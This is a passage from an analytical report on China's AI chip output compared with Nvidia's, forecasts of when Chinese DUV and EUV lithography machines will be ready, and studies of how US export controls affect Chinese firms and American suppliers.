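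Even 11% is probably too high, because Huawei would run short of processor dies. The Ascend 960, which Epoch AI expects to be Huawei's main AI chip in 2028, has twice the power of the 950 and uses the same manufacturing process, so it probably needs about twice as much silicon. At a yield of 36% for 400 mm² dies, 11 million of these chips would take almost 90,000 wafers a month, more than the entire advanced capacity SemiAnalysis forecasts for SMIC in 2027. Better yields or Huawei's own factories could make up the difference, but memory would no longer be the only limit on production.

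Epoch AI expects China's disadvantage to shift from HBM supply toward computing power per gigabyte of HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which gives it almost 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the HBM gap to shrink to 11 times but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to about nine times, leaving its total about 100 times larger. Additional Chinese HBM does less to close the gap if Chinese processors fall further behind.

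Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 is much rougher and deliberately optimistic. It assumes that China devotes 600,000 wafers a month to HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia's projected output for 2028 is about seven times that.

### Why the estimates differ

Published figures for Huawei's output differ by a factor of four or more for the same year. The lowest comes from the US Commerce Department, which said in June 2025 that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure far too low. One possible reason for the gap is that the lower figure may cover only what Chinese factories could make on their own, which would leave out most of the 910Cs Huawei was selling because they used dies made by TSMC.

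| Estimate | Huawei's AI chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2025 | 200,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 805,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | |
| CFR, middle case, 2025 to 2027 | 400,000, then 1 million, then 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% |
| CFR, high case, 2025 to 2027 | 800,000, then 2 million, then 4 million | 5%, then 4%, then 2% |
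| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Just under 4% |
| Epoch AI, 2026, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | About 0.5% |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI have similar estimates of how many chips CXMT's HBM could support in 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000, close to Epoch AI's 240,000. The two forecasts of Huawei's total output differ almost entirely because of memory other than CXMT's HBM. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought the foreign HBM it had would run out by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI finds some left over. They also dismissed phone-type memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then built half of its planned output around it. They may still be right about its usefulness, since the 950PR is a poor chip for decode.

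CFR published its estimates in December 2025, after the Trump administration announced it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any the US had previously approved for export there. McGuire argues against such sales in *China's AI Chip Deficit* and calls the high case very aggressive, saying that its 800,000 chips for 2025 are double the highest public estimate. But SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 in September, and Epoch AI has since settled on 800,000, so the high case is better described as realistic for 2025. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which doesn't match the September report but is close to its forecast for 2026.

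This hardly weakens McGuire's conclusion. The high case has 2 million chips for Huawei and 6.75 million for Nvidia in 2026, both more than Epoch AI's estimates, but the share is about 4% either way. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 1% to 2% for 2026, between Epoch AI's results with only Chinese HBM and with every kind of memory. The estimates differ on how many chips Huawei makes, but in all of them Nvidia is at least 15 times ahead in 2026.

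CFR's figure for 2027 may be slightly too low. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 950s that year, because Huawei had scheduled the 960 for the last quarter. In September 2026 Huawei moved the first version, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). If half of the 4 million chips in the high case were 960s, Huawei's share would be 3% instead of 2%. But the earlier launch doesn't guarantee that many 960s. At the event where it announced the change, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

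### Other Chinese designers

All these figures leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors. Cambricon is the best known, and its chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Alibaba, Baidu, Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. On that assumption, the Chinese total for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output.

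But Nvidia has competitors, including Google and AMD, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia uses only 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If the rest of the HBM supports about as much computing power per stack, China's share of world production is about 2.4%.

The production plans of Cambricon and the others can't simply be added to Huawei's, because they all need the same HBM and many of the same SMIC wafers. Cambricon's sales in the third quarter of 2026 fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, according to Popa. The company has also raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised prices by similar amounts. If one of Huawei's competitors gets a larger share of CXMT's memory, Huawei will probably make fewer chips, and China's total may hardly change.

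### Larger packages and larger systems

Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with each generation, from the 950 to the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. The 950 series has smaller dies, which made it easier to manufacture, but each unit of computing power therefore needs more packages and memory. SMIC's processes can provide little of the planned improvement because the 970's probable process, N+4, is only about 20% denser than N+3. If the rest of the fourfold increase came from using more silicon, a 970 would need about 3.3 times as much as a 950, or roughly 2,700 mm².

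Huawei would have to join six or seven dies of the present size in one package, or return to larger dies and accept lower yields. If each die has a 98% chance of being attached successfully, 96% of two-die packages survive, compared with 87% of seven-die packages. Larger packages are also more expensive to lose, because they contain more good silicon and HBM. Chinese packaging companies have long experience, so it is sensible for Huawei to look for improvements in packaging, but TSMC is also making larger packages for Nvidia.

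Connecting more chips is probably Huawei's most effective way so far to make up for weaker ones. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. In both systems, any chip can send data to any other at full speed, though each Nvidia chip has more than twice the bandwidth. A large group of weak chips can then do the work of a smaller group of strong ones, as long as the software divides the work well. This requires more switches, optical parts and cables, which take up space, use electricity and break down. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use is less of an obstacle there than in many countries.

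The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, but not all at full speed. Data passes from a rack of 64 chips to a group of 1,024 and then to the whole system, and congestion can delay messages between distant chips. The system suits mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many parts for each piece of text. Epoch AI thinks such a system could be competitive if its software is good, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to check this.

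Large systems also don't increase the number of chips. All the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill about 130 SuperPoDs. According to AsiaOne, Huawei said in September 2026 that it had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but didn't say how many chips they contained. If each system had 384, they would contain about 400,000 chips in total, which is plausible given Huawei's output in 2025.

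### Stacking logic by 2030

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding, the stacking method in its newest phone processor, for AI chips, starting with the Ascend 990 in 2030. Memory could eventually go directly above or below the processor too. Data now enters a processor mostly through its edges. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples the area for computing but only doubles the length of its edges, so large processors are hard to keep supplied with data. Connections across the whole face of the die would avoid this problem.

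The gains from Huawei's phone chip are smaller than they sound. Huawei reports a 41% cut in power use and a 13% higher top speed, but Epoch AI points out that the power saving comes from running the chip more slowly at a lower voltage, while the higher speed comes at full voltage. Heat from the buried layer of the two-layer chip also has to pass through the other layer, and an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone processor.

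Stacking dies also lowers yield. If 70% of Huawei's phone dies work, as Epoch AI assumes, about half of two-die stacks would work. At the same defect rate, only about 1% of stacks would work with 800 mm² dies, and 13% with dies the size of the Ascend 950's. These figures assume that the factory bonds dies without testing them first. Testing them and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of this loss, although a bad bond would still destroy two working dies.

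China can buy the machines for that method from Besi, a Dutch company whose sales to China face no export controls. China's share of Besi's revenue rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, though sales of other kinds of equipment could explain part of the rise. Export controls do cover tools for filling the vertical connections with metal, which become more important when a chip has three or more layers.

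Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in its Ascend series, and to use a much denser process than Huawei's. Stacking may therefore improve Huawei's chips without helping it catch up with Nvidia.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100-equivalents measure how well a chip could perform if it never had to wait for data or software. The 910C is rated at 0.79 H100-equivalents, but researchers at DeepSeek found that it performed 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire. Using their figure for the 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would reduce Huawei's 2026 output to about 800,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of Nvidia's. The software for Ascend chips is also much less mature than Nvidia's, so the 950 may fall short of its rating too. If Chinese developers keep using and improving that software, the same chips will become more useful.

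Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would supply 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, about three times the equivalent percentages for computing power. Bandwidth may be the more relevant measure for a company that mainly wants to run trained models for many users. Software can matter more than either measure. In one SemiAnalysis test, the same Nvidia rack produced almost five times as much text per chip when engineers changed only the program that ran the model.

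## Forecasts of when China will catch up in lithography

Predictions of when China will have an EUV machine range from 2027 to the 2040s, partly because forecasters use different milestones. For ASML, the possible milestones span 14 years. It shipped demonstration machines from 2006, a full prototype in 2010 and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC began using EUV commercially in 2019, for 7 nm chips, and TSMC's 5 nm production followed in 2020.

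In August 2025, volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median answer of November 2027 to the question *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023). AI Futures Project objects that the question depends on the words "fully functional", which a single prototype might satisfy many years before any factory relied on such machines.

### ASML's history as a yardstick

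AI Futures Project and The Substrate published a joint forecast in June 2026. The forecast estimates when Chinese immersion DUV machines will enter large-scale commercial use for 7 nm chips, and when Chinese EUV machines will do so for chips at 5 nm or finer. It adds the time ASML and its customers took to reach these milestones to a Chinese starting point. Half of the calculations start from the beginning of development. The other half match China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and count forward from there.

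| Goal | Time the industry or ASML took | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, 7 nm | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, 7 nm | 27 years, from ASML's first 248 nm machine (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first 248 nm machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, 7 nm | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
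| DUV, 7 nm | 11 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to 2018 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | 23 years, from an EUV research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, 5 nm | 23 years, as above | Start of serious development, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | 12 years, from ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 to 2020 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
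| EUV, 5 nm | 14 years, from ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2020 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The forecasts centre on about 2035 for DUV machines and 2038 to 2041 for EUV machines. AI Futures Project concludes that anyone who expects either kind of machine in the 2020s needs a strong justification. The two ways of counting give similar answers, but this supports the forecasts only modestly because both rely on the same company and mostly on the same two end dates, 2018 and 2020.

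### How far the yardstick can be trusted

AI Futures Project admits that ASML is its only example. Nikon also made immersion machines, but AI Futures Project leaves it out because ASML has 98.7% of that market. No other company can be added for EUV, because Nikon and Canon both worked on it but never brought a machine to market. ASML's history therefore shows how long success took, but not how likely it was. The dates are best read as estimates of when China will succeed, if it does.

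The starting points could also be chosen differently. ASML shipped its first 193 nm machine in 1998, 20 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. SMEE had a 193 nm prototype in 2011, so the same gap gives 2031. ASML's first immersion machine dates from 2004, 14 years before 7 nm production, and SMIC was testing a Chinese one in 2025, which gives 2039. These alternatives widen the original range of 2032 to 2038 by only one year at each end, so the DUV forecast is fairly robust.

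The EUV forecast depends on which milestones are treated as equivalent. A Chinese state programme made EUV a research task in 2008, seven years before the earliest date AI Futures Project considers. If that programme corresponds to the 1997 consortium, adding 23 years gives 2031. But CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* dates the first EUV research to 1981, and if the programme corresponds to that research, adding 39 years gives 2047. Comparing machines is more reliable because it depends on what China has built rather than when a ministry wrote a plan, but it still requires judgement. AI Futures Project ranks the Shenzhen machine below ASML's 2010 prototype because the Shenzhen machine relies on foreign parts. Treating the two as equal would move the forecast to 2035.

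The 30-year gap for DUV probably overstates the time China needs. Between 1988 and 2018, the industry had to work out the transistors, resists and etching methods of a 7 nm process, and nobody had a reason to build a lithography machine for 7 nm chips until that was done. SMIC already runs such a process on ASML's machines, so a Chinese toolmaker has customers who know exactly what they want. On the other hand, ASML grew out of a Philips project with years of research behind it, while SMEE started nearly from scratch.

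### What could make China faster or slower

AI Futures Project lists reasons to move its dates in either direction but doesn't combine them into a final forecast. China knows which approaches worked for ASML and can skip the failures. It can also hire people who did that work. In CSET's 2021 survey, seven industry experts rated technical talent about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. SMIC is a precedent, since it became a serious competitor after Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, arrived with a group of engineers. ASML restricts who may work on EUV, but privacy laws make it hard to keep track of former employees, and their contracts are hard to enforce in China.

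Espionage could also help China catch up sooner. China has hacked ASML several times, and a former employee took trade secrets to China, though ASML thought the loss was unlikely to be material to its business. Stolen drawings are probably less useful than experienced engineers, because much of the difficulty is in getting the parts to work together.

The Chinese state also removes a doubt that slowed ASML's suppliers, who didn't know whether EUV would ever be profitable. Chinese suppliers know that their government wants the machine. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 EUV machines a year, whereas ASML's early customers wanted tens, so Chinese suppliers might also sell more.

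Most reasons to expect delay concern experience. Zeiss and Trumpf led their fields before they worked on EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university or state research. Chinese chipmakers are also less experienced than ASML's partners and reluctant to use domestic machines. A fab also needs advanced deposition, etching and measuring tools to test an EUV machine at 5 nm, and many of these tools are under export controls.

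Most of China's advantages help it build a first machine, but most of its handicaps come later, when suppliers have to deliver consistent parts and fabs have to run the machine for months. Progress so far fits this pattern. ASML's demonstration machines came nine years after the 1997 consortium, while the Shenzhen prototype, helped by foreign parts, came about four years after serious development began in 2021. China could stay that far ahead of ASML's schedule and still need a decade to reach production.

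### AI as an aid to toolmakers

ASML developed EUV without modern AI, so its history may overstate how long China will need. An EUV machine relies on millions of lines of code, and AI Futures Project thinks coding agents could already help with that. Software is also used for measurement and for computational lithography, which calculates how to distort the pattern on the mask so that it prints correctly. Later AI systems might run better simulations, plan experiments or operate automated laboratories. AI Futures Project does not quantify the effect but calls it a large source of uncertainty.

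A simple formula shows what the effect depends on. If a project would take T years, and AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, it now takes

T × (1 − f + f / s)

Twelve years passed between ASML's 2008 demonstration machines and 5 nm production. If AI made a third of that work ten times faster, the 12 years would shrink to 8.4, and the forecast of 2037 would become 2033. If AI could speed up only a tenth of the work by the same factor, the forecast would be 2036. In the first case, a further tenfold speedup would save only about four more months, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

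So the speed of the AI matters less than how much of the work has to happen in a laboratory or a fab, which for EUV is probably most of it. ASML spent years making the light source stronger and the machines more reliable, and no simulation can fully replace running a mirror for a year to see whether it lasts. But better designs from AI would need fewer such trials, and AI can search test data for the cause of a fault. AI could plausibly save a few years, which makes the early end of the yardstick's ranges more likely than the late end.

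Even if AI helps China build a lithography machine sooner, the gap with ASML may not shrink, because ASML can use AI too. China may also have less AI to use. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that American AI models should pull further ahead of Chinese ones because American companies are adding computing power much faster.

### Banks, executives and analysts

According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the bank UBS forecast in September 2026 that China would make immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years (2028 to 2031) but was unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten (by 2036). UBS looked mainly at patents for light sources and lasers, and judged China to be about where ASML was in 2004. EUV entered mass production 15 years after that, so China would reach the same point in 2041 if it took as long.

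Patents are a rough measure of progress, and the light source is only one of the hard parts. If China's mirrors are further behind than its lasers, UBS's comparison overstates China's progress. But it may also understate that progress, since China now has a prototype that produces light, while ASML had no demonstration machine in 2004.

UBS seems to expect China to succeed in DUV lithography several years before AI Futures Project does, but they are forecasting different things. A toolmaker could meet UBS's description of success by building many 28 nm machines, but that would not meet AI Futures Project's.

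ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that China was 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips because it lacked EUV, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). Shilov's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* reported that he gave the same figure in 2024. If both statements were accurate, China advanced about as fast as the leaders in those two years, and at that pace it would reach today's frontier between 2036 and 2041. The head of Zeiss gives a similar figure for EUV, about 15 years, according to Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026).

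Fouquet's figure fits lithography machines better than finished chips, where SMIC's planned N+4 process would leave a gap of about eight years. ASML and Zeiss also benefit from seeming hard to copy. ASML still sells DUV machines in China, so Fouquet also has a commercial reason for warning that excessive restrictions could make Chinese companies invest more in their own technology.

Patel sounds much more optimistic, but his forecast for EUV differs little from AI Futures Project's. He said China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 and would also have working EUV machines, though not many. He also said that ASML had needed another five to seven years to get EUV from the laboratory into mass production. Adding that to 2030 gives 2035 to 2037, close to AI Futures Project's earliest dates.

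Forecasts differ more on DUV. Patel thought China might make on the order of 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, though he called any such estimate "a shot in the dark". Aishengna reportedly plans to make 20 immersion machines in 2027, so if all 100 were immersion machines, output would have to grow by about 70% a year. That is possible with enough state money, but only if Chinese suppliers can replace the lenses and stages that the industry now buys from Japan. Patel sees no reason why China couldn't largely catch up in chipmaking over a longer period if AI develops slowly, but he warns that estimates for 2035 have enormous margins of error.

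In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), the EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho says China could demonstrate a single EUV machine but considers one for high-volume production unlikely in the next ten years. His forecast and those of UBS, Patel and AI Futures Project are broadly compatible. The last three are not independent, however, because they all compare China with ASML, and all three will be wrong if ASML's history is a poor guide.

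The Chinese government has an earlier target of making working chips with the EUV prototype by 2028, but this doesn't mean volume production. According to SemiWiki, the chip executives who proposed a trial 7 nm line by 2030 also wanted the problem of integrating EUV components solved by then. AI Futures Project infers from the proposed trial line that large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese DUV machines would come in the early 2030s, near the start of its own forecast range.

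A Chinese machine that arrived in 2037 would only match what ASML's customers were using in 2020. China would also have to build many machines to catch up in capacity. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and hopes for more than 80 in 2027, according to 快科技.

### Crowd forecasts and their record

Volunteer forecasters have been far more optimistic than the specialists. In June 2026, 51 of them gave an 87% chance of "yes" on Metaculus' question *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*, which has a deadline of 2033. The question doesn't require a Chinese machine, so an end to export controls could also make the answer yes. Even so, 87% looks much too high. ASML's customers took nine years to get from its full prototype to commercial chips, and the deadline left China six and a half years to get there from a prototype that had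 made no working chips.

Metaculus forecasts can also swing widely. In autumn 2025, 26 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023) gave an 80% chance that this would happen by the 2028 deadline. ArFi means immersion DUV. By June 2026, the forecast for what appears to be the same question was 37%. The reports that Aishengna had started production came a month later. With so few forecasters, a few new or revised answers can change the forecast a lot.

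In late 2024, the crowd forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) was a 37% chance that a Chinese organisation would produce immersion machines for high-volume manufacturing before 2026. The machines had to handle at least 140 wafers an hour, and prototypes did not count. China almost certainly missed that deadline, because its most advanced known machine was still on trial at SMIC at the end of 2025.

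RAND did not score the question, but a common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A score of 0 is perfect. Since the outcome was no, the crowd's 37% forecast would score 0.37², or 0.14, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.01 for a forecast of 10%. The crowd correctly considered no more likely, but without much confidence. A single question can't show whether 37% was unreasonable, because events with a 37% chance usually don't happen.

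RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) reported a crowd forecast of a 45% chance that a Chinese EUV machine would be able to process 90 wafers an hour before 2030. That now looks much too high, because China would have to get from demonstration machines to a production model in about three years. ASML took from 2006 to 2017.

RAND also put these questions to a panel of experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists typically revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others'. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026) reports that the panel and the crowd named similar factors, and that the panel was slightly more accurate. The accuracy result is very thin evidence that experts forecast better, because it can rest only on the DUV question; the EUV deadline is still more than three years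 away. CSET's 2021 survey is even harder to check, because it asked when China would have an "internationally competitive" lithography industry without tying this to a particular machine or output.

Rumours have been less accurate than either group. In 2025 a picture of a supposed Chinese EUV machine spread on TikTok and X, along with claims of mass production in 2026. heise's *Lithography systems* correctly called the date unrealistic. Sceptics have been wrong too. ASML, for example, underestimated DUV for 7 nm chips. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating the arrival of a Chinese EUV machine as the date when Chinese chips will improve.

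### Whether the July 2026 machines change the dates

Aishengna's reported start of production fits well with the forecast that uses ASML's history as a yardstick. AI Futures Project matches Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype with ASML's 2007 machines. ASML shipped the NXT:1950i two years later, in 2009, so a Chinese equivalent should appear in about 2027. Aishengna's first machines are reportedly of roughly that class, which puts China on schedule or perhaps a year ahead. Potkin (2026), who named the company in a Reuters report, saw no immediate commercial threat.

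ASML then needed six more years to get from the NXT:1950i to the 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di. At the same pace, China would go from its 2027 machine to a 7 nm-capable one in 2033. That date would look too late if SMIC were using Chinese machines to print the finest layers of 7 nm chips in volume by 2030, and too early if the machines were still being tested at 28 nm by then.

Press reports have made the forecasts look more precise than they are. The headline of James (2026), *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, says the first viable Chinese machine for 7 nm chips is "to be completed by 2038". That year is the latest of AI Futures Project's four DUV dates, not any Chinese project's completion date. It refers to large-scale commercial use, which comes years after a first machine.

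Other headlines moved the dates the opposite way. UBS and Ahn both spoke of the next ten years, which run to 2036, but The Star's headline and TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* changed this to "this decade", which ends in 2030. Someone who read only those headlines might think UBS and Ahn consider a Chinese EUV machine likely in the early 2030s.

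## Studies of whether export controls slow or speed a rival

Forecasts based on ASML's history can't show whether export controls are delaying China's machines or bringing them forward. American officials wanted a delay. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls, national security adviser Jake Sullivan dropped the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. He called instead for "as large of a lead as possible", according to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*

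Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, quote people on both sides of the debate over the controls. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in April 2024 that Chinese technology was years behind and that the controls were working. René Haas, head of the chip designer Arm, warned that they force rival ecosystems "to grow up".

McGuire makes the fullest case for the controls, which he worked on at the White House. Other chipmakers buy better machines for each generation of chips, while SMIC has to get more out of the ones it has. In December 2025 McGuire calculated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and, on the companies' published plans, would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 debate with Mallaby, he argued that the controls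 set China back further each year because each generation of AI models needs more chips. Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but now has doubts, partly because Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent them in American data centres.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese competitors the energy and state support to develop faster. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) that because chip companies have very high fixed costs, American companies that lose sales in China have less to spend on research, while their Chinese rivals can grow and cut prices. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls the worst case a "death spiral" of falling revenue and falling investment. China bought 31.4% of the world's chips in 2022, and American companies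 supplied 53.4% of those, so the sales at risk were about a sixth of the world total. Reinsch says the controls also "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American toolmakers.

Both sides have something to defend, since Nvidia wants to sell in China and McGuire helped to write the rules.

### What the statistical studies measured

Most economists who study the controls use difference-in-differences. They take the change at affected firms after a control takes effect and subtract the change at similar unaffected firms over the same period. The result is reliable only if both groups would have followed similar trends without the control, which is doubtful when officials target firms because they are important.

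*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) covers companies on the Entity List, and *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) covers such companies' patents. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) covers American suppliers, and *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) covers exports.

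| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed Chinese firms, 2012–2024 | Unlisted firms in the same industries | Revenue −58%, jobs −33%, assets −36% |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 listed Chinese firms with patents | Firms in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patents −9.9%, or −14% adjusted for quality |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese importers of 59 products controlled in 2007 | Importers of 18 products that officials left out | Research spending +49%, patents +41% |
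| Crosignani and colleagues | 156 American suppliers of listed firms (126 for revenue) | The wider stock market; for revenue, similar exporters to China | Share price −2.5%, revenue −8.6% |
| Bonnet and colleagues | Exports of 32 chip-related products, 2017–2024 | The same products sold elsewhere, and uncontrolled products sold to China | US chip exports to China −21%, other countries' tool exports to China +66% |

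### Listed Chinese companies

Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms shrank but did not become less solvent. This partly reflects their sample, which included only the 149 of 1,227 listed firms with enough data. Each firm needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so the study leaves out any that closed sooner.

The 58% fall in revenue probably overstates the loss to China as a whole. A listed company can move business to a new affiliate, which the study can't detect, and its customers can switch to an unlisted Chinese competitor. The firms were also fairly small, with average sales of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) before the US listed them. Sales vary so little across the sample that it can't include SMIC or Huawei at their real size. SMIC has grown since the US listed it in December 2020, helped by strong demand for older chips and by American licences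 for some of its tools. Its sales in one quarter of 2026 were about 75% of its sales in all of 2020.

The two main patent studies reach opposite results, probably because they examined different kinds of control. The 2007 rule covered goods with possible military uses. Affected firms' imports of those goods fell by 89.5% from the US and by 55.4% from all countries, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of the same goods then more than quadrupled their patent applications in related fields. Applications started from a low base, though, and the share of suppliers filing any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

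The Entity List also discourages Americans from working with a listed company. Cao and colleagues found that the entire decline in patents came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. In fields that supply technology to sanctioned fields, Chinese patenting rose modestly, which is consistent with the results for suppliers after 2007.

Neither study covers the chip controls of October 2022. The 2007 comparison has another weakness. Officials decided which products to leave out of the controls partly by their military usefulness, so Beijing may have had its own reasons to support research on the products that stayed controlled.

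Other studies mostly find that listed companies do more research. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, and Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, both report increases in innovation. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, find no increase in research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity rises by 16.58% in the year after a listing, partly because of government subsidies. If intensity means research spending as a share of sales, as it usually does, it would rise by about 16% at a firm that kept the same research budget while its sales fell by 14%. Albertson and colleagues estimate that sales fall by 35% in the first year alone.

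Even a real increase in research may add little capability. Naura could double its research budget and only reproduce a machine that Lam Research has sold for years. Patent counts are no better a measure of capability, because Chinese local governments have long subsidised patents.

### Suppliers in other countries

Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the average American supplier lost $857 million in market value when the US listed one of its Chinese customers, or about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, and did not make up for the losses with new customers elsewhere within three years. The suppliers come from many industries, so the figures are only a rough guide to chipmaking. The US sometimes listed the same Chinese customer more than once, under different names or subsidiaries. The economists' estimate of lost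 revenue may be slightly too high, because it leaves out 17 cases in which a later listing caused a larger fall in the supplier's shares than the first.

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found a similar fall of 2.93% in American suppliers' shares and a rise of 3.48% in the shares of the listed firms' Chinese suppliers. The protected-market argument predicts this, though share prices show only what investors expect. Investors expected the October 2022 rules to hurt China's chip industry, and Caixin's *Chinese Semiconductor Stocks Nosedive as U.S. Tightens Chip Export Controls* (2022) reported that the industry's shares fell sharply.

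There is little sign of a death spiral so far. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, which covers buildings and machines rather than research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that CSIS looked at innovation in 30 companies and found no harm. The AI boom may be hiding some of the damage. In 2025 Nvidia expected new restrictions to cost it $8 billion in one quarter, yet its sales that quarter were more than 50% higher than a year earlier. ITIF (2025) estimates that American chip companies would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year of a complete break with China, but no government has imposed one.

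Revenue at the toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, including the years after the controls began, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024). The main reason was probably that Chinese fabs bought tools early to get ahead of future rules, so some of those sales replaced later ones.

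European and Japanese toolmakers gained even more. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the American controls raised the EU's tool exports to China by 139% and Japan's by 65%, but find no significant change in exports from the United States. I doubt the American controls caused all of that increase. It appeared after about eight months, which for the October 2022 controls means mid-2023. Chinese fabs were then rushing to buy tools before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect, and ASML was delivering machines ordered in 2022. Singapore's exports also rose, and these may include sales by American companies, which build many of their machines in Southeast Asia.

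*Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a study from the South Korean research institute KIEP, reports a 32.5% fall in China's imports of chipmaking tools. The fall was concentrated in regions with advanced or foreign-owned fabs, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. China's total tool imports later reached a record, so the study is better evidence of which factories lost access to tools than of how much the country bought.

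### Earlier cases of denial and catch-up

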